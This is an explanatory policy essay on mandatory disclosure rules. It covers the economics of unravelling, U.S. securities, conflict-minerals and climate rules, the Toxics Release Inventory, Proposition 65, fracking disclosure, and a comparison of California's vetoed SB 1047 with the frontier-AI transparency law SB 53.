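A company that knows its shares are worth more than buyers think has a reason to prove it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this motive can make almost every company disclose, even if no law requires it, a process economists call unravelling.

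Suppose companies are worth between $0 and $100 a share, spread evenly, and only each company knows its own value. If none of them publishes its accounts, buyers will pay the average, $50. Every company worth more than that can then gain by publishing; one worth $90 gains $40 a share. Once these companies publish, buyers know that the silent ones are worth less than $50, so they offer $25. Companies worth more than $25 then publish too, and the price of a silent company falls to $12.50.

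If every silent company is worth less than *t*, buyers offer *t*/2, so any company worth between *t*/2 and *t* does better by publishing. This process stops only at *t* = 0. Buyers therefore assume that a silent company has the lowest possible value, and every company except the worst does better by publishing.

If this worked in practice, a disclosure law would add little but paperwork. But it depends above all on buyers being able to verify what companies claim. If a company worth $10 can safely claim to be worth $90, buyers will ignore such claims and good companies cannot stand out. Audits and penalties for fraud help make claims credible, so even a market with voluntary disclosure needs a law against lying. Many claims about AI would be hard to verify, such as those about training data that Shen and colleagues found outsiders could not check.

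Disclosure also has to be cheap. If it costs $10 a share, a company worth *t* dollars a share publishes only when *t* − 10 is more than *t*/2, so companies worth less than $20 a share do not publish.

Buyers must know that the company has the information, too. Suppose they believe that half of all companies, good and bad alike, have no reliable figures to publish. A silent company might then be hiding something or might simply not know. If the companies that do know their value hide it when it is below *t*, a silent company is worth on average

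(0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100).

The process stops when this average equals *t*, at about $41. Every company that knows it is worth less than that can stay silent and pass for one that doesn't know its value. A law that makes companies measure something removes the excuse of not knowing, even if it doesn't require them to publish the result.

The theory also assumes that buyers notice when sellers withhold information and infer that it is bad. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), people often withheld bad results, and those who had to guess the results were not suspicious enough.

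Finally, the information has to affect what buyers will pay. If a factory releases 40 tonnes of solvent a year and its investors expect no fines, lawsuits or lost sales, its shares will sell for the same price whether or not it publishes the figure. The factory loses nothing by staying silent, so unravelling never starts. The argument against mandatory disclosure is therefore weaker for harm to outsiders than for facts about profit.

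### Did investors gain?

George Stigler (1964), an economist at the University of Chicago, compared new share issues from before the 1933 Act (1923–28) and after it (1949–55). He measured their prices against the whole market to remove the effect of general booms and slumps. In both periods, buyers did about a fifth worse than the market in the first year, and he concluded that registration had done little for them. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman disputed this the same year, partly because Stigler's figures for later years looked better under the SEC.

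Gregg Jarrell (1981) repeated the comparison, using a sample that began in 1926 and adjusting for risk. He found no sign that new shares in the late 1920s had been widely overpriced, contrary to what the law's supporters had believed. He also found fewer risky issues after 1933.

Hilke pointed out that both studies compared one period of mandatory disclosure with another. The New York Stock Exchange required outside audits from 1928, and by the early 1930s companies applying to list had to supply 22 kinds of information. From 1920 railways had to file public annual reports on a form with 591 headings. Most states had disclosure laws, and several already required nearly everything the 1933 Act later would. Kansas and the states that copied its law went further and demanded any inside information that might affect a security's value. A company could avoid these requirements only by selling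 in a few states.

The studies by Stigler and Jarrell show that adding federal rules to the existing ones made little difference to returns, but not what would have happened without any mandatory disclosure. Hilke wrote that testing this would require prices from before the Kansas law of 1911, few of which survive. Hilke also suggested that the drop in risky issues might have happened because of the states' stricter enforcement of merit review after the Depression.

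George Benston (1973) studied the 1934 Act by comparing companies on the New York Stock Exchange. About three-fifths of them had published their sales figures before the law required it. If those figures were valuable to investors, the shares of the other companies should have behaved differently once they had to publish too. Benston found no measurable benefit. But all the companies had already published their profits and most had outside auditors, so he was testing the value of one more item. Before the law, unravelling, with some help from the exchange's own rules, had still left about two-fifths of the companies on the country's leading exchange keeping their sales private.

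Congress created a clearer test in 1964, when it extended the reporting duties to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared those companies with listed ones, which already had to report. Between the time the law was proposed and the time it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of comparable listed companies. Those shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

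This is the best evidence that investors valued mandatory disclosure. Something else could have raised share prices over the long period from proposal to enforcement, but the smaller gain around compliance is harder to attribute to other causes. The evidence does not show how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who might have been profiting from secrecy. The law also introduced rules on shareholder votes and insiders' trades, so investors may have been paying for those as well as for the reports.

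Small companies fared worse. In 1999 regulators began to require companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation system for small stocks, to file reports with the SEC. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005) found that about three-quarters of those that had not been filing left for a less regulated market. Much of the cost of preparing reports doesn't depend on a company's size, so it burdens small companies more. Shares of the companies that stayed and began to file became easier to trade. Companies that had been filing all along also gained, perhaps because investors trusted the whole market more once the companies that didn't file had left. A company deciding whether to disclose has no reason to consider such benefits to others, which is an argument for requiring disclosure even where some companies disclose voluntarily.

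Disclosure seems to have helped investors most when companies had previously told them little, as in 1964. However, these studies measure share prices and trading by investors, who have money at stake and can sell if they dislike what they read. People who live near a mine or on a flood plain usually can't respond that way, because they have no shares to sell.

### Conflict minerals

In 2010 Congress used securities disclosure to protect people who were not investors. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were making money from mines, so Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required the SEC to make companies report on their minerals. The idea had support from both parties, and its Senate sponsors included Republican Sam Brownback and Democrats Russ Feingold and Richard Durbin.

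Under the rule, which the SEC adopted in 2012, a company must first work out whether its products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. If they do, it must ask whether the metal came from the Congo or a neighbouring country. If it may have, the company must investigate its supply chain and file a report. The company can lawfully keep buying from the same mine. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3–4 billion to begin complying.

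Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that the rule violated freedom of speech by requiring companies to describe their own products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the detailed investigation. Companies still had to ask where their minerals came from and file a disclosure with the SEC.

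The law changed what companies bought, but it may have hurt the people it was supposed to help. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018) compared Congolese territories with more and fewer mines, before and after the law. They estimated that the law increased battles by 44% and looting by 51% in territories with an average number of gold mines. One explanation is that buyers found it easier to avoid the region than to check each mine, and armed groups that lost income from minerals turned to robbery. The Congolese government also banned mining in the area for about six months, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the American law.

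In June 2026, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the Republican chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, asked President Trump to let the SEC lift or overhaul the rule. According to the Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access to mineral* (2026), they argued that the rule had weakened American access to minerals and helped China expand its influence in Central Africa. Dodd-Frank allows the president to have the rule revised or waived on national security grounds.

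### The climate rule

The SEC's climate rule never took effect. The agency adopted it in March 2024 to make companies report how they managed climate risks and what severe weather cost them. Larger companies would also have had to publish their own greenhouse gas emissions if these were material. The SEC had dropped an earlier plan to include emissions from suppliers and customers. A federal office that represents small businesses had questioned the breadth of that plan in 2022.

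That concession did not satisfy the opponents. The rule soon faced nine lawsuits, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule*. Most came from Republican-led states and business groups, but two environmental organisations sued because they thought the rule was too weak. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 and, under new leadership, stopped defending it in March 2025, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). That September, the appeals court paused the cases and told the agency to either formally reconsider the rule or resume defending it, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to scrap climate disclosure rules for public companies*.

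On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule. Public comment closed on 3 August, and the agency had announced no final decision by early December. According to *SEC Climate Rescission* (Dewey, 2026), the SEC argues that it may require only disclosures comparable to those that Congress listed in the 1933 and 1934 Acts. The SEC also objects to the rule as policy. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in the announcement that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (SEC, 2026).

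Disclosure appealed to Congress in 1933 partly because it left decisions to the market. Atkins complains that a disclosure rule can also push companies towards decisions that the government prefers. Supporters of the climate rule answer that it was for investors. Public pension fund managers told the SEC that the rule would provide valuable information that is not always available elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). A group of state financial officers welcomed the rule's rescission, which would save companies an estimated $7.9 billion, according to the West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*.

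### Does disclosure divide people once it targets conduct?

The unravelling argument helps explain the dispute over the climate rule. If investors price climate risk, a company with little of it already has a reason to say so, and many large companies do publish climate reports. Opponents can conclude that investors are not interested in whatever companies leave out, and that requiring companies to disclose it must serve some other purpose. The pension managers' complaint suggests that the conditions for unravelling do not hold. Companies may not have measured their risks, and investors may be unable to check or compare the claims of those that have.

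Still, a rule's purpose doesn't reliably predict how much people will fight over it. The underwriters of 1933 fought a law that required companies to disclose ordinary financial facts. The conflict minerals law was openly meant to change conduct, yet it began with sponsors from both parties. The serious opposition came when companies had to trace their supply chains and pay for the tracing.

The cost of complying with a disclosure rule may matter as much as its purpose. Section 1503 of Dodd-Frank requires mining companies to report their safety violations in their SEC filings. It is also meant to influence conduct, but it drew no comparable fight. The companies already had the figures, and a government website published them.

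That rule seems to have worked, too. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett (2017) compared mines owned by companies that report to the SEC with other mines. After the rule, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the mines it covered, relative to the others. Productivity also fell. Since the safety records were already public, Christensen and his colleagues think the reports made investors more aware of safety. Some facts about conduct may therefore affect share prices only after a law puts them in reports that investors read.

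The minerals and climate rules both had aims beyond investors' profits and were both expensive, so they can't show whether purpose or cost matters more, and one uncontroversial rule for a small industry isn't enough to settle the question. Congress specifically ordered the disclosures on minerals and mine safety, while the SEC wrote the climate rule under its general powers. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* warns that if courts accept the agency's new reading of those powers, other disclosures without a close link to the statute or to financial information will be at risk. Supporters of such rules would then have to win a vote in Congress for each one.

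## Why did the United States order disclosure of toxic releases, and did pollution fall?

In December 1985, the House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 for a rule requiring companies to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The rule became the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which many people now treat as the standard example of disclosure that works.

### From Bhopal to a one-vote majority

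On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas. The American company Union Carbide owned most of the plant. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, puts the toll at more than 2,500 dead and over 200,000 injured. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted more than 6,900 toxic releases in five years, with 135 deaths. In August 1985, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred residents to hospital, according to EPA's *TRI Program Milestones*. The company had not alerted the local authorities because its staff expected the gas to stay on the site.

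Congress was already renewing Superfund, the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste dumps, so members put their responses to Bhopal in that bill. *Congress in 1985* (Leonhart, 1986) compared the two chambers' versions. The Senate wanted emergency plans, and data sheets on the chemicals kept at hazardous waste facilities. The House also wanted annual reports on all releases of chemicals that can cause chronic illness.

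The annual reports came from an amendment by two Democrats, Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*, the bill already required companies to inform the public about some 400 extremely toxic chemicals, and the amendment extended this to routine releases that carry long-term risks. A list of stored poisons helps a fire crew during a leak, but a yearly total is more useful to neighbours who want a factory to release less benzene, which causes leukaemia. After Bhopal, both chambers accepted the case for emergency information, but the House split over information that people could use against a factory running normally.

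The chemical industry and the Reagan administration lobbied against the reporting rules, and John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the House energy committee, warned that even the neighbourhood hairdresser would have to report. The League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund*, a campaign group's record of the vote, attributes public demand for the rules to the Bhopal disaster.

During debate on the bill that same day, the House also voted by a wide margin to reject a right to sue polluters, according to the League of Conservation Voters.

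| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Make oil and chemical companies pay most of the cleanup costs | 220 | 206 |
| Make companies report routine toxic releases publicly | 212 | 211 |
| Let victims of toxic waste sue for damages in federal court | 162 | 261 |
| The final Superfund law, October 1986 | 386 | 27 |

Disclosure drew much more support than liability, as one would expect if milder measures are more popular. But a tax on particular industries drew slightly more support than disclosure, even though it would have cost those industries far more.

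The House passed the final law by 386 to 27, according to the roll-call archive Voteview, five days after the Senate had passed it by 88 to 8. These margins are weak evidence of support for disclosure, because the law was mainly about providing some $9 billion to clean up waste dumps. A member who disliked the reporting rule could no longer reject it without also rejecting the cleanup, a few weeks before an election. In *Taxes, Torts, and the Toxics Release Inventory*, Hamilton (1997) studied the Superfund votes and found that, among members with similar general support for environmental programmes, votes on particular measures depended on the costs and benefits to their own districts. Voters are less likely to notice a technical amendment than the passage of a law, so members have more freedom to protect local companies when voting on amendments. Some later accounts, such as Westword's *Informed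 Decisions*, give 212 to 211 as the vote on the whole law, which makes it look much more divisive than it was.

President Reagan threatened to veto the bill over money. His administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1985), issued five days before the House vote, lists objections to the cost, citizens' lawsuits and fixed cleanup schedules, but none to reporting, though the Edgar-Sikorski amendment had not yet passed. Both chambers promised to stay formally in session so that Reagan could not kill the final bill by leaving it unsigned (Fogarty, *The Congress*, 1987). He signed it reluctantly on 17 October 1986. In the EPA administrator's statement that day, *Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act*, Thomas (1986) complained only about a new tax on business in general.

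After Bhopal, Representative Timothy Wirth sought binding limits by proposing to designate 85 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, but nobody introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The Clean Air Act's existing provisions for such pollutants also made limits hard to set. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, explains that the EPA had to base standards on health alone, without considering cost. For a chemical with no known safe dose, that implied a limit of zero, which would have been enormously expensive, so the agency mostly avoided setting limits. By 1990 it had regulated only seven toxic air pollutants under those provisions. Because the law was so strict, most toxic releases had no specific federal limit. A reporting rule avoided this problem because it did not require the EPA to decide what level was safe.

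### How the inventory works

The reporting rule is section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed as part of the Superfund law. Other sections set up local committees to plan for accidents and require companies to tell the committees and the fire department what chemicals they store.

Under the original rule, a plant had to report if it was a manufacturer, employed at least ten full-time workers and handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. This excluded Dingell's hairdresser. The threshold is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) for a chemical that the plant merely uses, such as a cleaning solvent, and 25,000 pounds for one that it makes or processes into a product. Congress phased in the 25,000-pound threshold over three years, starting from 75,000. Because the thresholds apply to the amount handled, a plant that handles slightly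 less can release nearly all of it without reporting.

The first list had about 320 chemicals. According to EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*, the agency expanded it to more than 600 in 1994, and in 1997 extended reporting to mines, power plants and four other industries. In 2019 Congress added more than 150 PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, with a reporting threshold of only 100 pounds.

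For each chemical, the plant states how much it released into the air, water and soil and how much it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The plant works out the amounts itself, using measurements it already has or reasonable estimates, and the law does not require it to install monitors. For example, it might subtract the solvent in its waste drums from the solvent it bought and assume that the rest evaporated. The EPA puts the results in a public database. A plant may ask to keep a chemical's name secret, but only 28 of more than 19,000 did so in the first year.

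Reporting started late and badly. The law gave the EPA until June 1987 to issue the reporting form, according to Hamilton's book on the inventory, *Regulation through Revelation* (2005). The agency did not issue its final rule until February 1988, less than five months before the first reports were due. About 10,000 of the nearly 30,000 plants that the EPA thought the law covered did not report. Congress's auditors found in 1990 that most of the non-reporters were small or medium-sized companies that had not heard of the rule. Each of the EPA's regional offices had two full-time employees to enforce it. Bui writes that the agency checked the quality of reports at only about 50 plants, and that researchers widely regard the 1987 figures as unreliable. Most comparisons therefore start in 1988.

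### When did opposition fade?

Before the first figures came out, a corporate lawyer predicted "panic in the streets". Wolf collected many such warnings from industry, including one from an official at the manufacturer Johnson Wax that public reaction to the figures would lead to more regulation. Companies that expected more regulation had no reason to welcome disclosure as a cheap alternative to limits. Wolf found that environmental groups did not expect much from the law at first and considered it minor compared with laws that restricted pollution.

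The interests of large and small companies later diverged. In 1992 the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, asked the EPA to exempt plants with small releases. It calculated that this would eliminate 90% of the reports, and that the remaining reports would still cover at least 85% of the releases. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the larger companies, opposed the plan. It argued that every plant would have to do complicated calculations to learn whether it was exempt, and that new reports would be hard to compare with old ones. Its members had already paid to set up their reporting, which may have made them less willing to support a change that mainly helped smaller companies.

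On the same day in 1994, the EPA nearly doubled the list of chemicals and let plants with very little waste file a short certificate instead of the full form. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Bennett Johnston, a Democrat from Louisiana, then sponsored a bill that would have cut the list drastically. The bill failed. By 1996 a politician could win votes by defending the inventory, and President Clinton used the bill against Dole in that year's election.

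Arguments about the scope of the Toxics Release Inventory continued. In 2005 the EPA proposed to raise one reporting threshold tenfold and to collect reports every two years instead of annually. The House voted 231 to 187 in May 2006 to stop this, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Toxics Release Inventory*. The agency still adopted a weaker version of its plan that December, and Congress reversed it in 2009 through a spending law. In 2019 Congress added PFAS to the inventory through a defence bill that passed with large majorities from both parties.

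Broad agreement to keep the inventory seems to have formed in the early 1990s, several years after it began. Even its critics mostly tried to shrink it rather than abolish it. No similar agreement formed about how much companies should report. In 2006, after nearly two decades of published reports, the amendment to protect the inventory passed, but it would have failed if 22 of its supporters had changed sides.

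### Did publication make companies cut releases?

Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and only three states and the District of Columbia reported an increase. But nobody had collected such figures before 1987, so researchers cannot compare releases before and after the law. They have looked instead for signs that publishing the figures pressured companies.

James Hamilton (1995) studied share prices in June 1989, when the EPA first published the national figures. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, beyond what general market movements would explain. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher releases. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most and found that they later cut their releases more than other companies in their industries. This fits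 the idea that investors punished polluters and managers responded. But companies with surprisingly bad figures may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make, and might have made them anyway.

Madhu Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that chemical companies whose shares fell after repeated publication of their toxic releases released less on site but sent more waste elsewhere, and their total waste hardly changed.

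Bui found a statistical flaw in the share-price studies. They treated each company as a separate piece of evidence, although all the figures came out on the same day. If oil prices happened to drop that day, many polluting companies would have lost value together. Suppose a study covers 400 companies, and the correlation between any two companies' returns is only 0.05 after allowing for the market. The standard error of the average return is then about 4.6 times, √(1 + 399 × 0.05), what it would be if the companies were independent. A loss that seemed to be four standard errors from zero would be less than one. When Bui corrected for this, petroleum companies showed no significant loss. This makes Hamilton's result for other industries less certain, but does not disprove it.

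Bui linked refineries' toxic releases to confidential census data on their operations. The refineries had become much cleaner since 1987, and their toxic releases fell as they spent more on the controls that binding rules required for ordinary air pollution. Equipment that captures smog-causing vapours, for example, also captures benzene. Lower output and switches to unlisted chemicals did not explain the improvement. Refineries released less per unit of output in states with their own goals for cutting toxic pollution, so Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments information they could act on.

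### Did the air get cleaner?

Companies write their own reports, so reported pollution can fall when actual pollution does not. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the drops in measured concentrations.

They also checked whether the figures followed Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of naturally varying numbers in which about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid did, but the companies' reports did not. This suggests that some plants were guessing or misreporting, though it does not show how far off their figures were.

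The reporting threshold can also make a fall in pollution look larger than it is. Suppose a workshop uses 10,500 pounds of solvent a year and 90% of it evaporates. It reports a release of 9,450 pounds. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, which is below the threshold, and reports nothing, although 8,910 pounds still evaporate. The public total falls by 9,450 pounds even though the workshop released only 540 pounds less.

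Lori Bennear (2008) could study this in Massachusetts because the state also collected data on chemical use. She estimated that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases could have come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold. Those plants did use less of the chemicals, so part of that decline was real. Massachusetts also made companies draw up plans for reducing toxic chemicals, so her estimate may not hold for other states.

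Several binding rules took effect in the same period:

- From 1986, the EPA phased in restrictions on putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills.
- The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 listed 189 toxic air pollutants and told the EPA to base limits on what the best-controlled plants already achieved. This removed the obstacle that had stopped it from acting before.
- The United States ended most production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer by 1996. One was 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a common solvent for cleaning metal and one of the chemicals in the inventory.

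One attempt at a binding limit largely failed in 1991, when a court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The main limits under the 1990 amendments came too late to explain much of the decline before 1994, although companies could prepare for them, and the law gave extra time to those that made large cuts early. Disclosure probably contributed to the decline, but the 45% figure overstates its effect, and no study has separated the effects of disclosure and binding rules across all industries.

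### California's warnings

California voters approved a different kind of disclosure in November 1986, a few weeks after Reagan signed the federal law. Proposition 65 passed with about 63% of the vote, despite opposition from industry and the governor. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. It also sets a binding limit by prohibiting businesses from discharging those chemicals into sources of drinking water.

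A business can skip the warning only if it proves that the exposure is low enough. For cancer, this means that a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case among 100,000 people. If a business fails to give a required warning, private citizens can sue it and keep a quarter of any penalty.

For a landlord or a hotel, putting up a sign is usually cheaper than testing, so Californians see warnings in car parks, hotels and shops. Most of the signs give little idea of the size of the risk. A manufacturer has more to lose from a cancer warning on its product and may prefer to change the ingredients. After the law took effect, companies removed a toxic solvent from correction fluid and reduced the lead in crockery. When researchers from the Silent Spring Institute, a nonprofit laboratory, interviewed managers at 32 manufacturers and retailers, most said the law had led their companies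 to reformulate products. Managers may exaggerate such efforts, but the examples show how a warning can change a product even if shoppers ignore it. The law requires no warning below a certain exposure level, which gives manufacturers a definite target, much as a binding limit would.

### Fracking fluids

Fracking releases oil or gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from federal rules that protect drinking water from underground injection, which left regulation to the states. Vermont, New York and Maryland eventually banned it. The main producing states, where a ban would have eliminated many jobs and much tax revenue, instead required companies to disclose the chemicals they used. Wyoming did so in 2010. Texas passed a disclosure law in 2011, but after voters in the city of Denton banned fracking in 2014, the state prohibited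 local bans.

The rules let companies withhold trade secrets, and they did so far more often than companies reporting to the toxics inventory. In a 2015 review of reports to FracFocus, the main public register, the EPA found that companies had withheld about 11% of ingredient entries.

Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon (2023) nevertheless found that water quality improved. They compared concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater in rivers and streams in fracking areas before and after each state introduced disclosure. Concentrations fell, mostly because companies polluted less per unit of production and only partly because they drilled less. The companies also used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills. They found evidence that public pressure contributed.

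The water measurements are stronger evidence for disclosure than the decline in reported toxic releases, because they did not come from the companies and they began before the disclosure rules. States also introduced the rules at different times, which makes it easier to separate their effect from national trends. However, some states tightened their rules on wells and wastewater in the same years, so disclosure may not be the only cause of the improvement.

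### The inventory in 2026

The Toxics Release Inventory is still in force. EPA's *Original TRI Regulations*, a page updated in February 2026, describes annual reporting as a current requirement. The list of chemicals is still growing because the 2019 law automatically adds PFAS when the EPA takes certain regulatory steps. It added nine more for the 2025 reporting year, with reports due by 1 July 2026.

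Other pollution registers have less secure support. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending its greenhouse gas reporting programme, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group.

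## Why did California pass a transparency law after a stricter bill was vetoed?

Congress turned to toxic release reporting partly because the Clean Air Act made limits so hard to set. California's legislature, by contrast, first agreed on limits for frontier AI. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which combined limits with disclosure requirements, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept most of the disclosure requirements but dropped most of the limits. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Governments rarely decide on a strict and a mild version of the same rule so close together.

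### What the two bills required

The table compares the final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the law Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, or of costly modified versions; computing providers | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
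| Shutdown | the developer must be able to shut down the model and all copies it controls | no rule |
| Testing | the developer must assess the model before release and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | the developer describes its own approach and publishes a summary of the results |
| Release | illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties | legal, if the developer follows its own framework |
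| Published framework | yes, precise enough for an outsider to check compliance | yes, with no required level of precision |
| Audit | every year from 2026 | none; the developer says how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Liability | the attorney general may sue for damages, including punitive damages | civil penalties only |
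| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | protects employees who work on critical safety risks |

If a developer's model gave a beginner some real help towards making a pathogen, SB 1047 would have required the developer to decide before launch whether the risk was unreasonable, and would have prohibited the launch if it was. SB 53 lets the developer launch the model if its own framework allows this and it publishes a summary of the test for this risk.

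SB 1047 would have let developers judge the risk themselves, without needing a licence, though the attorney general could have disputed their judgement in court. Courts would have considered, among other factors, how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company could not have been sure in advance what a court would find unreasonable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A year later the company opposed SB 1047, even though it was milder than licensing.

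The shutdown rule disappeared in two steps. An Assembly committee amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability. *SB 53* (2025), the official bill analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stresses that this was "a disclosure requirement only". The final law omits the disclosure requirement too.

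The duty to report incidents also became narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also covered thefts that had not harmed anyone, but later amendments removed that requirement.

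For a model that cost $200 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's fine is smaller but also applies when a developer fails to publish a required document, so SB 53 is arguably stricter about paperwork.

### The legislature supported both

Two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and LegiScan's *CA SB53*, reproduce the official votes.

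| Vote (for–against) | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first vote | 32–1, May 2024 | 37–0, May 2025 |
| Assembly | 48–16, August 2024 | 59–7, September 2025 |
| Senate, final text | 30–9, August 2024 | 29–8, September 2025 |

When the Senate passed SB 53 unanimously in May 2025, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the requirements for published frameworks and incident reports in July, so the votes on the final text are a better comparison with SB 1047. The two bills won almost identical support in the Senate, with 78% of those voting in favor of SB 53 and 77% in favor of SB 1047, but SB 53 did better in the Assembly, where it won 89% compared with 75% for SB 1047.

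SB 1047 won 48 votes in the Assembly, and SB 53 won 59. The difference could have mattered if the legislature had tried to override the veto, because an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly. But California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years, so in practice Newsom's decision was final. If the legislature's approval had been enough, California would have had a binding limit on frontier AI in 2024.

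### Why did Newsom sign one and not the other?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted a law informed by "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

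SB 53 does not address Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, which was its focus on large models. It has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so its main duties apply to even fewer developers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold. Business groups that opposed SB 53 made the same argument as Newsom, pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model cheaply. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, which suggests that the focus on large models was not his decisive reason for vetoing SB 1047.

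The new bill does better on the governor's other objections. It sets no safety standard that could burden a model's harmless uses, and it requires companies to supply some of the evidence he wanted. A threshold that misses dangerous small models is also easier to accept in a law that gathers information than in one the public relies on for protection.

Newsom did not mention lobbying in his veto message, but he did note that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Gluck (2024) wrote in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the veto came amid "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. The industry was divided, though. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs after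 Wiener softened it that August, partly in response to the company.

A year later, no leading developer campaigned against the final text of SB 53 in the same way. Trade associations still opposed it, but Newsom signed it, so general industry opposition was not enough to stop a bill. Opposition from the largest developers may have been enough to stop the earlier one, but two decisions by one governor can't establish this, because the bills differed so much in what they required.

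Federal policy had also changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to a federal AI Safety Institute that was developing guidance on national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted "especially absent federal action by Congress". By September 2025 President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety and turned federal policy towards deregulation, and Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom's condition for acting alone was therefore easier to meet, whatever the bill contained. Some version of SB 1047 might have had a better chance in 2025, but this was never tested because Wiener returned with a disclosure bill instead.

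### "Trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a report on governing frontier AI from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly argued against SB 1047 that summer. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, was one of the draft's outside reviewers.

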